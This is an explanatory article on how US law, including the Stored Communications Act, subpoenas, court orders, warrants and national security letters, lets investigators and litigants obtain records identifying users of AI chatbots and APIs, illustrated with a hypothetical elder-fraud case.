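# Compelled disclosure of platform users' identities and its use in investigating AI misuse

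## Identifying an AI user: the parties, the records and the basic legal terms

Compelled disclosure is a legal process that forces a company to hand over records about its users. Police, prosecutors, government agencies and private litigants use it to find out who is behind an online account. Police demands for private online data are as old as the internet, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models now receive such demands too. These companies hold the same sort of account records as an email service, and often the text of users' prompts and the model's replies. Most of the large AI companies are American, so US law governs most of these demands.

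Suppose a detective in Ohio is investigating a fraud in which pensioners received emails from a supposed grandchild in trouble abroad. In one email, the sender forgot to delete the last line, in which a chatbot offers to make the letter sound more urgent. The phrasing makes the detective suspect one company's model, and she wants the sender's name. The company has an account, but its holder may have opened it with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card, or it may belong to another business whose app runs on the company's model and has its own users.

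Her first difficulty is that she has a text but doesn't know which account it came from. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, tells government agencies that a request must contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. So she might first ask the email provider about the address that sent the email, or the bank about the account that received the money. She could instead ask the AI company to search its users' conversations for the letter, but that exposes people she has no reason to suspect.

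AI misuse here means using a model for fraud, hacking, help with weapons, or sexual imagery of children or of real people who did not consent. It also includes copying a model by sending it a great many prompts and training a rival on the answers. Some of this is plainly criminal, with or without AI. Copying a model may be only a breach of the provider's terms, in which case the provider can bring a civil suit but a search warrant is unavailable, because warrants are for suspected crimes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, though a report is only a suspicion.

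### The parties and their records

The investigator is whoever seeks the user's identity. That can be a detective, a federal agency, or a company or private person with a lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) publishes separate instructions for civil litigants who want user data.

The AI provider is the company that runs the model and gives others access to it. Many people use a model through the provider's own chatbot, in which case the provider deals directly with the account holder. Others reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The API customer is the person or firm that holds the secret key to the API, and the provider ties that key to a billing account. The end user is the person whose request reaches the model. If a tutoring firm builds a homework app on a rented model, the firm is the API customer and the pupil is the end user.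 The AI provider may never learn that the pupil exists, so the firm may be the only place an investigator can get the pupil's name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urges government agencies to send their requests directly to the customer where they can.

Subscriber information is the basic data on who opened an account and how they pay for it. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, part of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986, lists the items it covers. These include name, address, session times, length of service, any temporarily assigned network address, and the means of payment, including any card or bank account number. For a chatbot account, that could mean the name its holder gave at sign-up, the card that pays the monthly fee and the internet address behind each session. If the name is false, an investigator can still trace the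 card number to a bank and the network address to an internet provider, and ask those companies next.

Non-content records are everything a provider holds about an account except the substance of its communications. They include subscriber information and usage logs. A log might show that one API key sent 40,000 requests to a particular model in one night, and how long each request was. EFF compares this kind of data to what a postal worker can infer from a sealed letter. Usage logs seldom include a person's name, but they can show that an account was active in the minutes before a fraudulent email was sent.

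Content means the prompts and the responses. OpenAI also counts files as content, including a photograph that a user uploads for editing. Content can identify people better than the sign-up form does, since a user who registers under a false name may still ask the chatbot to improve a CV that gives their real one. OpenAI and Anthropic both sort the demands in their published reports into content and non-content requests, with names and payment details in the non-content group. The reports therefore don't show how often investigators asked for subscriber information alone.

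### Subpoenas, court orders and search warrants

A subpoena is a written command to testify or to hand over documents or data. No judge has to approve it before it is issued. In a federal criminal case, under the U.S. Code's *Rule 17. Subpoena*, the court clerk signs and seals a blank form and the requesting party fills in the rest. The civil rule, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reproduces for litigants, lets an attorney sign a subpoena without going to the clerk. Prosecutors issue grand jury subpoenas in the name of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes. Agencies issue administrative subpoenas where a statute authorizes them to.

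The information an investigator subpoenas only has to be relevant to the investigation, and usually nobody checks its relevance in advance. The recipient can object, and a judge may then cancel or narrow the subpoena under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 17 if compliance would be "unreasonable or oppressive". EFF points out that this is often the only time a court reviews a subpoena. Court review therefore often depends on whether the company, or a user who has heard about the demand, is willing to go to court.

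In the law of online records, a "court order" usually means an order under the SCA for a provider's records, rather than anything a judge commands. A judge grants it only if the government offers "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The Ohio detective could meet that test for an account she can connect to the fraudulent email, for instance through a shared network address. A general belief that swindlers use chatbots would not be enough. Congress set this standard in 1994. Before then, the government had to show only reason to believe the records were relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry. A provider can ask the judge to narrow an order if the records are unusually voluminous or complying would be an undue burden.

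A search warrant is a judge's permission to search for and seize particular things. Under Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, an officer submits an affidavit (a written statement under oath) or other information, and the magistrate judge must issue the warrant if this establishes probable cause. Probable cause has no exact definition, but the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* describes it as a "fair probability", which is more than reasonable suspicion but less than "more likely true than false". The warrant must also describe specifically what the officer may search and take, a requirement meant to prevent open-ended searches.

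Unlike a warrant to search a house, a warrant for online records does not require an officer to be present, so the company's own staff look up the account and send back the data. According to EFF, a provider typically cannot contest a warrant before complying, because a magistrate has already approved it. An investigator must therefore prove more to get a warrant than a subpoena, but the company then has less room to resist.

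### The constitutional interests at stake

The right to speak anonymously comes from the First Amendment, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". After a school official complained, the state elections commission fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on campaign literature. She died during the case, and her executor appealed to the Supreme Court, which struck the law down by seven votes to two.

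Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that an author's decision to stay anonymous is part of the freedom of speech. The author may fear retaliation or social ostracism, or may want privacy. Because the Ohio law burdened core political speech, the state had to show that it had tailored the law narrowly to an overriding interest. Ohio cited the need to prevent fraud and libel, but it already punished those directly, and its ban also covered leaflets that nobody thought were false. Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". He conceded that people may abuse the right to hide fraud, and that a state might be able to justify a more limited identification requirement.

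That concession leaves ample room for the detective's request, because she wants one name after a crime, while Ohio required every pamphleteer to sign in advance. It is also unclear how far *McIntyre* covers a prompt, which a user addresses to a company's computer and perhaps to no human reader. The case applies more clearly when someone publishes a model's output under a pseudonym, such as a satire of a local politician, and the politician sues to learn who wrote it.

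The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, but it does not bind private litigants. Courts usually begin by asking whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the government obtained. Under the third-party doctrine, people traditionally have no such expectation in records that a company holds. The doctrine goes back to two Supreme Court cases. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Congress passed the SCA partly to fill the resulting gap in protection for electronic messages, as the Congressional Research Service's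 *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Investigators had used an SCA court order, which requires "specific and articulable facts", to get records of the cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The records contained an average of 101 location points a day. The Supreme Court held that acquiring seven days of such data was a search, for which the government generally needs a warrant. The majority treated the data differently from cheques and dialled numbers because a log of someone's movements reveals far more about their life, and because phone users do not share it in any real sense, since they can avoid creating it only by disconnecting the phone.

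Whether *Carpenter* protects data in an AI account depends on the type of record. A name and a card number resemble the bank records in *Miller*, so the third-party doctrine probably still covers them. Prompts are harder to classify. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of their emails, so the government needs a warrant to obtain it. But according to Fallon, a lawyer who follows these cases, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no such expectation in unprotected Google searches.

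A one-line prompt can be close to a search query, while a month of conversation about an illness is much closer to private correspondence. The legal trend favours the user, because the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter* to location records that people had agreed to let Google keep. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the ruling "casts serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

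### From an account to a person

If the company gives the detective a name, she has identified the account holder, but she still has to prove who typed the prompts. The account holder may share a password with a spouse or an office. A thief may also have taken over the account. OpenAI's policy includes a compromised account among the exceptional reasons for not notifying the holder about a demand. One person can also have several accounts, and Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* state that the number of accounts in its reports is not a count of unique users.

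Investigators who get names from a technology company therefore usually have more work to do. In the *Chatrie* investigation, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google gave the police three names after a bank robbery, and a grand jury charged one of those people only after further police work. In the Ohio case, that work might mean finding a draft of the letter on a suspect's laptop or tracing the pensioners' money to an account the suspect controls.

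## Which legal order unlocks which AI record under US law

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) sets how much the Ohio detective must show before the AI company has to give her anything. Section 2702 forbids providers to volunteer their users' data, with exceptions, and section 2703 lists the orders the government can use to compel disclosure. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual explains that the Act's drafters considered the text of a stored email more private than the name on the account. The government therefore needs a stronger order for content than for subscriber information.

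The right order depends first on whether the Act covers the provider. If it does, the order also depends on whether the item is content or a record, and on who is asking for it.

### Does the Act cover an AI provider?

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications", and email is the usual example. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. In 1986, this might have been a firm that ran other companies' payrolls on its mainframe.

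One company can be both a communication service and a computing service. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for messages that the recipient had not yet opened, and as computing services for opened ones. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) reasons from this case that a chatbot company probably fits both definitions, since it transmits prompts and replies and then stores them as the user's chat history. Lawyers on a conference panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) agreed that many chatbots probably fit both, but conceded that the Act's dated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. According to *From Prompt to Production*, there was no known reported decision on whether a chatbot conversation is an "electronic communication" under the Act.

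One appeals court's reading of the Act could exclude most consumer chatbots. Adrian Pina, awaiting trial for his brother's murder, sought the brother's social media messages from Snap and Meta. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that both companies fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. The statute's text gives this reading some support. Its rule for remote computing services covers content if the provider holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access it to provide any other service. A company that trains its next model on users' chats arguably has such authority. On that logic, coverage could differ between two users of the same chatbot if only one has switched off training.

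*Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) argued that the decision upset a decades-old understanding of the Act. Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado later ran Google's law enforcement team. EFF asked the California Supreme Court to reverse the decision, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in a February 2025 brief. The Chamber's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists the case as pending. The ruling is weak because it would exclude too much. Email companies scan messages for spam, and Google for years scanned them to choose advertisements, so the same reasoning could remove email from a law that Congress wrote largely to protect it.

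Federal investigators have so far acted as if the Act covers AI companies. When a Homeland Security agent in Maine applied for a warrant to OpenAI, the agent's affidavit cited the Act's warrant provisions for content held by a communication service (section 2703(a)), content held by a computing service (section 2703(b)(1)(A)), and records held by either (section 2703(c)(1)(A)). The Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, treats this as the government conceding that the Act applies.

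She also acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The agent never specified which kind of service OpenAI was supposed to be, and may have pasted the paragraph from a template for email warrants without asking anyone in Washington. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. Neither case binds a court deciding the question.

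### Content or record?

The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A prompt has meaning, but it is unclear whether it is a communication when the user addresses it to a machine and no other person reads it.

Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue from the Act's history that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly, knowing that people would upload data purely to have a computer store or process it. They conclude that the definition "does not require the involvement of some 'other'" (quoted in Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*). On this view, a prompt sent off for processing is content, much as payroll figures uploaded for processing would have been in 1986.

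Pfefferkorn also draws on how courts treat web browsing. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data exchanged between a visitor's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though there is no human at the server's end. They have disagreed more about which parts of these exchanges are content, but they have counted search terms and entries in online forms. She classes the model's reply as content too, whether it is text, an image or a video.

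This seems the better reading, although some of the authority cited for it is weak. Colorado Lawyer also relies on *Frank v. Gaos*, a suit against Google for passing users' search terms to other websites. It infers from the settlement that search terms are protected content, but a settlement doesn't decide questions of law.

Some data in an AI account is harder to classify as content or records. According to Pfefferkorn, an email's subject line counts as content but the rest of the header does not. By analogy, the title a chatbot gives a conversation ("Urgent letter to grandmother") is probably content, even though the user never typed it. The same is true of a label such as "suspected phishing" from the provider's misuse filter, because it reveals what the chat was about. The number of words in the prompt, however, is a record.

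### What the government needs for each item

Subscriber information is the easiest to get because a provider must disclose it in response to an administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(c)(2). It includes the subscriber's name, address, telephone or other subscriber number, network address, session times, telephone connection records, start date and length of service, types of service used, and means of payment.

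Congress added session times, network addresses and payment details to the list in 2001. The earlier list suited telephone companies and would have been of little use in identifying someone who signed up to a chatbot under a false name.

For an AI account, "types of service" would probably show whether the holder used the chatbot or the API, and on which plan. The list does not cover the rest of the usage log, so the government needs a court order under section 2703(d) or a warrant to get it. An agency investigating telemarketing fraud needs only a formal written request to get a telemarketer's name, address and place of business. That might help against a firm that sells sham investments through AI-voiced calls.

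The "specific and articulable facts" test in section 2703(d) is stricter than the relevance standard for a subpoena and looser than probable cause. An investigator can often meet it with records she has already subpoenaed. Suppose the detective subpoenas the subscriber information and finds a false name, a prepaid card and a list of sessions, three of which began a few minutes before three of the fraudulent emails were sent. She can cite that timing to a judge as her specific fact and ask for the usage log for those evenings. If the log shows short requests and letter-length replies each time, she is closer to the probable cause she needs for a warrant to read the requests and replies.

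The text of the Act gives content surprisingly little protection. It requires a warrant for content that a communication service has held in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older content, and for content held by a remote computing service, the government may use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if it first notifies the customer, and it can often delay the notice. Under the definition quoted in *Hately v. Watts*, "electronic storage" covers only temporary storage on the way to delivery and storage for backup. A chat history that the user can scroll through may be neither. Read literally, the Act could let the detective obtain last winter's prompts without showing probable cause.

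*United States v. Warshak* (2010) closed most of this gap. Investigators had used a subpoena and a court order to obtain about 27,000 emails from Steven Warshak's internet provider. The Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to get email content, and that the Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows otherwise, as Best Lawyers recounts. The court still let prosecutors use the emails as evidence because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

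*Warshak* concerned email and binds federal courts in only four states, including Ohio, but technology companies follow it nationwide. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) commits the company to requiring "a valid warrant or equivalent" before disclosing content to US law enforcement, except in emergencies. According to Pfefferkorn, xAI's policy requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but doesn't specify which of these applies to prompts.

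*Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on phone location data, makes *Warshak* harder to challenge. The ruling's official summary likens location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. However, Congress has not changed the statute's text, and Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace the exceptions with a single warrant rule for all content.

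The table assumes that the Act covers the provider and that courts apply *Warshak* to prompts.

| AI record | What US police or prosecutors need | What a private litigant can get from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, account identifier, network address, session times, plan, payment details | Subpoena | Yes, with a civil subpoena |
| Rest of the usage log: number and length of requests, model used | Section 2703(d) order or a warrant | Yes, with a civil subpoena |
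| Stored prompts, replies and uploaded files | Warrant | No, unless the user consents |
| Chat titles and misuse labels that reveal the subject | Probably a warrant | Probably not |
| Future prompts, captured as the user sends them | Wiretap order | No |

A wiretap order is harder to get than an ordinary warrant, and Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers call it a "superwarrant". In federal cases, a district judge must issue it.

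### What a provider may hand over by choice, and to whom

Section 2702 bars a provider that serves the public from disclosing content to anyone unless an exception applies. The provider may disclose content if the user consents, or if it needs to do so to run the service or protect its own rights or property. The exception for rights and property matters when someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of prompts, because the provider is then the victim and can take those prompts to the FBI or use them in its own lawsuit. Providers may also include content with their reports of child sexual exploitation to the national clearing house, and may disclose it to government agencies in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

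Another exception is of limited use to AI companies. In the copy of section 2702 that Harvard hosts, a provider may give police content that appears to concern a crime if it obtained the content "inadvertently". An engineer who comes across a blackmail letter while fixing a bug could rely on this exception, but a company that runs filters to find such letters probably could not.

These exceptions are best read as allowing a company to disclose information but not requiring it to. Pell and Salgado want Congress to make that explicit.

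The rule for records is much looser when the requester is not from the government. The last exception for records, in the copy that Fresno State hosts, allows disclosure "to any person other than a governmental entity". A provider could therefore give a customer's name and payment details to an advertiser without breaching this Act, though it might breach its own privacy policy or a state privacy law. It could not volunteer the same details to the detective unless another exception applied.

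A private litigant can therefore get a name but not the prompts. The Act allows a provider to give records to a private person, so a civil subpoena can compel it to. The Act prohibits the provider from disclosing content unless an exception applies, and the exceptions do not include civil lawsuits. Courts have enforced this limit strictly. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court held that civil subpoenas to service providers for content are unenforceable, and in 2008 a federal court in Virginia quashed a civil subpoena to AOL because the Act has no exception for civil lawsuits. Criminal defendants face the same bar because they aren't the government either, so Pina's lawyers needed Snap and Meta to fall outside the Act altogether.

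Litigants can avoid the bar by requesting the records from the user. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court held that the Act did not excuse the city from producing text messages stored by its pager company, because the city had the right to ask for them. The court ordered the city to authorize their release. *Colorado Lawyer* predicts that courts will treat chat histories the same way, since a user can log in and download them. OpenAI may refuse to produce data on a litigant's opponent if the litigant hasn't first sought it from the opponent.

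The method works only once the litigant knows who the user is. A plaintiff with an anonymous opponent has to get the subscriber information from the provider, name the person in the lawsuit and then demand the chats. The user may still have a defence. In June 2026 a New York judge quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, a businessman who was representing himself in a contract dispute. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), the judge ruled that Recchio's chats were legal work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. The other side said it would appeal.

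A provider has less protection when it is itself being sued, and a court may then order it to produce chats in bulk. In the copyright litigation between The New York Times and OpenAI, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection that this would invade users' privacy, partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, National Law Review reports. The order covered a random sample of chats and included safeguards for users' identities, so a litigant cannot use it to look up a particular person.

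### If the Act did not apply

If a court followed the California reasoning and held that an AI provider is neither kind of service, the first effect would be to lift the ban on voluntary disclosure. The provider could show a user's prompts to the police, an employer or a former spouse, limited only by its contract with the user and by other privacy laws. Its promise to insist on a warrant would be a company policy, which it could change.

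Civil litigants would gain the most. The Fourth Amendment would not restrict them, and they could subpoena prompts directly from the provider, subject to the usual objections about relevance, burden and privilege.

Records would be easier for police to get. Without section 2703(d), a grand jury could subpoena a complete usage log on the same showing it needs for a name. Only the Constitution would protect prompts. Before *Chatrie* was decided, the lawyers on Perkins Coie's panel argued that the Fourth Amendment should protect them anyway. They compared chats with the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. Chatbots are becoming indispensable in the way phones are, and a chat history records a person's thoughts over months and can be obtained by police with almost no effort. *Chatrie* has since strengthened that argument.

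There are still arguments against Fourth Amendment protection for chats. The panel thought a user might have less protection if a chatbot passes the data on to plug-ins or other companies' AI agents. In a 2026 fraud case against Bradley Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's conversations with Claude, partly because users consent to a privacy policy that lets the provider collect what they type. Agents had seized the documents from Heppner's home, so the judge did not have to decide whether the government needs a warrant to get chats from Anthropic. Privilege also depends on confidentiality between a client and a lawyer, so Rome's *AI and Privilege* goes too far for present purposes when it concludes from the case that AI platforms are not confidential. A court could still borrow Rakoff's reasoning to deny Fourth Amendment protection.

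Investigators, too, would lose the benefit of two provisions in the U.S. Code. One lets them order a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. The other shields a provider from lawsuits when it complies with a valid demand, and without it a cautious company might contest more demands.

The Constitution would probably still require the police to get a warrant, but a user in a bitter divorce or a dispute with an employer depends on the Act for protection.

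### When the customer is another company

The Act's categories don't fit API accounts well. Suppose a pupil uses the tutoring firm's homework app, which runs on an AI provider's model, to write threats to a teacher. The provider's "subscriber or customer" is the firm, so a subpoena to the provider produces the firm's name, its bank card details and probably its server's network address. Any information the provider has about the pupil is in the prompts, and the government needs a warrant for those.

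The firm is also a provider, and the Act may well cover it because it offers the public processing and perhaps the ability to send communications. If so, the detective can subpoena the pupil's name from the firm but needs a warrant to read what the pupil typed. A company that runs a model only for its own staff doesn't serve the public, so section 2702 does not stop it from volunteering an employee's prompts to the police.

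The Act may protect prompts sent through an API better than prompts typed into a consumer chatbot. AI companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, and a provider that only processes a request and returns the answer closely resembles the 1986 concept of a remote computing service, even under the California court's reading. Monitoring for misuse complicates this, since the provider may then look at the content for its own purposes.

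It is less clear who can consent to disclosure. For a remote computing service, the subscriber's consent is enough, so the tutoring firm could let the AI provider release the pupil's prompts. For a communication service, the sender or the recipient has to consent. This distinction decided *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), a case in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, where many of the large AI companies are based. The court held that a pager company had broken the Act by giving a city transcripts of a police officer's text messages. The city paid for the account, but the court classed the company as a communication service, so the city's consent was not enough. Courts would also have to decide whether the sender of an API prompt is the pupil who typed the question or the firm whose software rewrote it and passed it on.

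An investigator can avoid much of this by going to the API customer first. In *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017), the Justice Department's computer crime section advised prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself where that is practical and will not compromise the investigation. The business knows where its data is, and its lawyers can raise any claim of privilege. Meanwhile, prosecutors can ask the cloud provider to preserve its copy in case the business deletes its own.

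The guidance predates chatbots, but its reasoning also applies when a company rents a model through an API. An established tutoring firm probably has a lawyer who will answer a subpoena and a database that links each prompt to a pupil. If the API customer is a shell company set up to run the fraud, a letter to its director would only warn the suspect. Under the guidance, prosecutors may then have to go straight to the provider.

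## Subpoenas issued without a judge's approval

If the Ohio detective wants only the account holder's name and card number, she can ask the county prosecutor for a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. A federal agency can sign an administrative subpoena if a statute allows it, and the FBI can use a national security letter when it investigates terrorism or foreign spying. All three can be used to get much the same basic records, but they differ in who may sign them, whether the company may tell the user, and what someone has to prove to block them.

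### Administrative subpoenas

Congress gives agencies subpoena power through separate statutes, usually for particular purposes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can demand records for immigration enforcement under 8 U.S.C. § 1225(d), and for customs investigations under 19 U.S.C. § 1509, which calls the demand a summons. The Justice Department can use 18 U.S.C. § 3486 to investigate health care fraud and child sexual exploitation, which would probably include using an image model to make sexual pictures of a real child. No comparable statute covers ordinary fraud, so federal agents on the grandchild case would normally use grand jury subpoenas.

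An agent fills out a form with the account name, the records sought and a deadline, then sends it to the company's legal department. If the SCA covers the company, the agent can get only the subscriber information listed in section 2703(c)(2). The company can refuse without violating a court order. EFF points out that the agency must then either drop the demand or persuade a court to enforce it.

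An agency that does go to court has a fairly easy task. Under *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, it must show that its investigation has a legitimate purpose, that the records are relevant to that purpose, that it doesn't already have them, and that it followed its own procedures. It does not need probable cause. A challenger can still win by proving bad faith, but Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a tracker of rulings against the Trump administration's investigations, notes that courts have historically deferred to the government on these subpoenas. Arguing that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute is often easier, because that doesn't require proving anyone's motives.

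### Grand jury subpoenas

Prosecutors issue grand jury subpoenas at their own discretion, and the jurors seldom ask for them. Bonnie Greenberg, a former federal prosecutor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026), said that a prosecutor only has to ask a legal assistant to type one and have it served. Under the SCA, a grand jury subpoena can obtain the same subscriber information from a provider as an administrative subpoena. But a company that ignores a grand jury subpoena risks fines, and an individual who ignores one can go to jail.

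The company or a user with a legal interest in the records can ask a judge to quash the subpoena, but neither is likely to succeed. Greenberg saw one such attempt in 37 years as a prosecutor, and it failed.

The main reason is *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991). A Virginia grand jury investigating the shipment of obscene material across state lines subpoenaed the business records of several companies under one owner. An appeals court blocked most of the subpoenas because prosecutors had not shown that the records would be relevant and admissible at a trial. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that a grand jury's job is to find out whether anyone committed a crime, so prosecutors can't be expected to know in advance what the evidence will prove.

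Courts therefore presume that a grand jury subpoena is reasonable. Anyone who disputes its relevance must show "no reasonable possibility" that the category of records will produce information relevant to the general subject of the investigation. That is especially hard without knowing the subject. The Court recognized this problem and suggested that a judge could make prosecutors reveal the general subject first, if necessary only to the judge. It also said that grand juries may not choose targets out of malice or an intent to harass.

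When a grand jury is investigating what an account did, a user who wants to stay anonymous will almost never defeat the subpoena by arguing that their identity is irrelevant, because the identity of the account's owner is plainly relevant. The user has to argue instead that the investigation is improper, or that the First Amendment requires the government to meet a higher standard.

The Supreme Court did not decide the First Amendment question in *R. Enterprises*, and federal appeals courts disagree about it. They start from *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), which required reporters to testify to grand juries about their sources but suggested that an investigation in bad faith would be treated differently. The Eighth Circuit held in 1996 that when a subpoena burdens First Amendment rights, the government must show a compelling interest and a sufficient connection between the information and the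 investigation. The Fourth Circuit declined to add such a test when it considered *R. Enterprises* on remand in 1992.

The Ninth Circuit sided with the government in 2017, in a case much closer to the unmasking of an AI user. A grand jury in Arizona was investigating possible fraud by a government contractor and wanted to identify employees who had reviewed the firm anonymously on Glassdoor, a site for rating employers. Glassdoor objected on the reviewers' behalf. The court applied *Branzburg*, found no sign of bad faith and enforced the subpoena. Under this approach, users can lose their anonymity even if, like these reviewers, they are only potential witnesses and not suspected of a crime.

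Where courts ask only about good faith, the outcome depends on what a challenger can prove about prosecutors' motives. *The Subpoenas Are Coming* (2025), a guide for lawyers who defend journalists, focuses on what counts as bad faith and how a subpoenaed reporter could prove it. Some recent challenges have succeeded. In March 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington quashed two subpoenas to the Federal Reserve after finding that their main purpose was to press its chair, Jerome Powell, to lower interest rates or resign. In June Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz quashed six subpoenas to Minnesota officials, relying on public statements by President Trump and senior members of his administration. Both rulings are in Just Security's tally of at least 16 grand jury subpoenas that courts had blocked or prosecutors had withdrawn by July 2026.

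The challengers in those two cases were public bodies and officials with good lawyers, and the president's hostility to them was publicly documented. An anonymous user with a few hundred readers will rarely have similar evidence of hostility.

Grand jury secrecy can keep users from learning why a judge barred a company from telling them about a subpoena. The secrecy rule binds jurors and prosecutors but not the company that receives the subpoena, so prosecutors who want the company to stay silent need a gag order from a judge. Google received a subpoena for the records of Jason Foster, a former Senate Judiciary Committee lawyer, along with a gag order. Foster's organization, Empower Oversight, later asked to see the government's applications for the gag order. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*, the federal appeals court in Washington held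 that the grand jury secrecy rule overrode any right of public access to the applications.

### National security letters

The FBI can demand records from a communications company by sending it a national security letter under 18 U.S.C. § 2709. An official who ranks at least as high as the head of a field office must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American may not be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. No judge or prosecutor has to review the certification.

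The FBI can use the letter to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. The statute also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", but Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the FBI could demand only the four listed items. The FBI cannot use the letter to obtain content, and payment card numbers aren't on the list, although other statutes let the FBI send similar letters to banks. Section 2709 applies only to communication services, so it might not cover an AI provider that a court classed purely as a computing service.

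The FBI can add a gag to a national security letter without going to court by certifying that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company can insist on judicial review of the gag, and the government then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it. To have the letter itself set aside, the company must show that complying would be unreasonable, oppressive or otherwise unlawful. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask a court to order it to. The gag prevents the company from telling the user about the letter, so any challenge has to come from the company.

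Companies may publish the number of national security letters they receive only in broad ranges. X, formerly Twitter, spent years trying to publish more detail about national security demands it received in 2013, and lost in the Ninth Circuit. EFF warned that the court's reasoning could let the government gag virtually anyone who deals with the government, including witnesses to crimes. That is a very broad reading of a decision about classified surveillance figures. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, so the ruling stands.

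A national security letter would suit a case in which a foreign intelligence service uses an AI model to write malware, but a detective in Ohio could not use one.

### From customs summonses to a grand jury

The best recent evidence of how these subpoenas work in practice comes from the Trump administration's efforts since 2025 to identify social media users who criticize Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, or report its agents' locations.

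In September and October 2025, DHS used its immigration subpoena power to demand identifying data on four Google and Meta accounts. It also sent Meta two customs summonses about Facebook and Instagram accounts that documented ICE activity. Users went to court, arguing that DHS had exceeded its statutory authority and was retaliating against protected speech. DHS withdrew all the demands and, in the customs case, agreed not to issue similar summonses again. According to Just Security, no court ruled on whether the four immigration subpoenas were lawful.

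The customs summonses were easier to challenge because Section 1509 is for investigating imports, and in a 2017 report DHS's own inspector general had criticized the use of the same law to unmask a critic. ICE nevertheless used it again on 4 March 2026, when an agent in Virginia sent Reddit a summons for the name, address, phone number and other data of one user. The Intercept's *A Redditor Criticized ICE. Trump Is Trying to Unmask Them* (2026) covers the case. In the summons, ICE threatened court proceedings if Reddit failed to comply and "requested" that the company keep it secret indefinitely. Because the request was not a gag order, Reddit was free to tell the user, and did so two days later.

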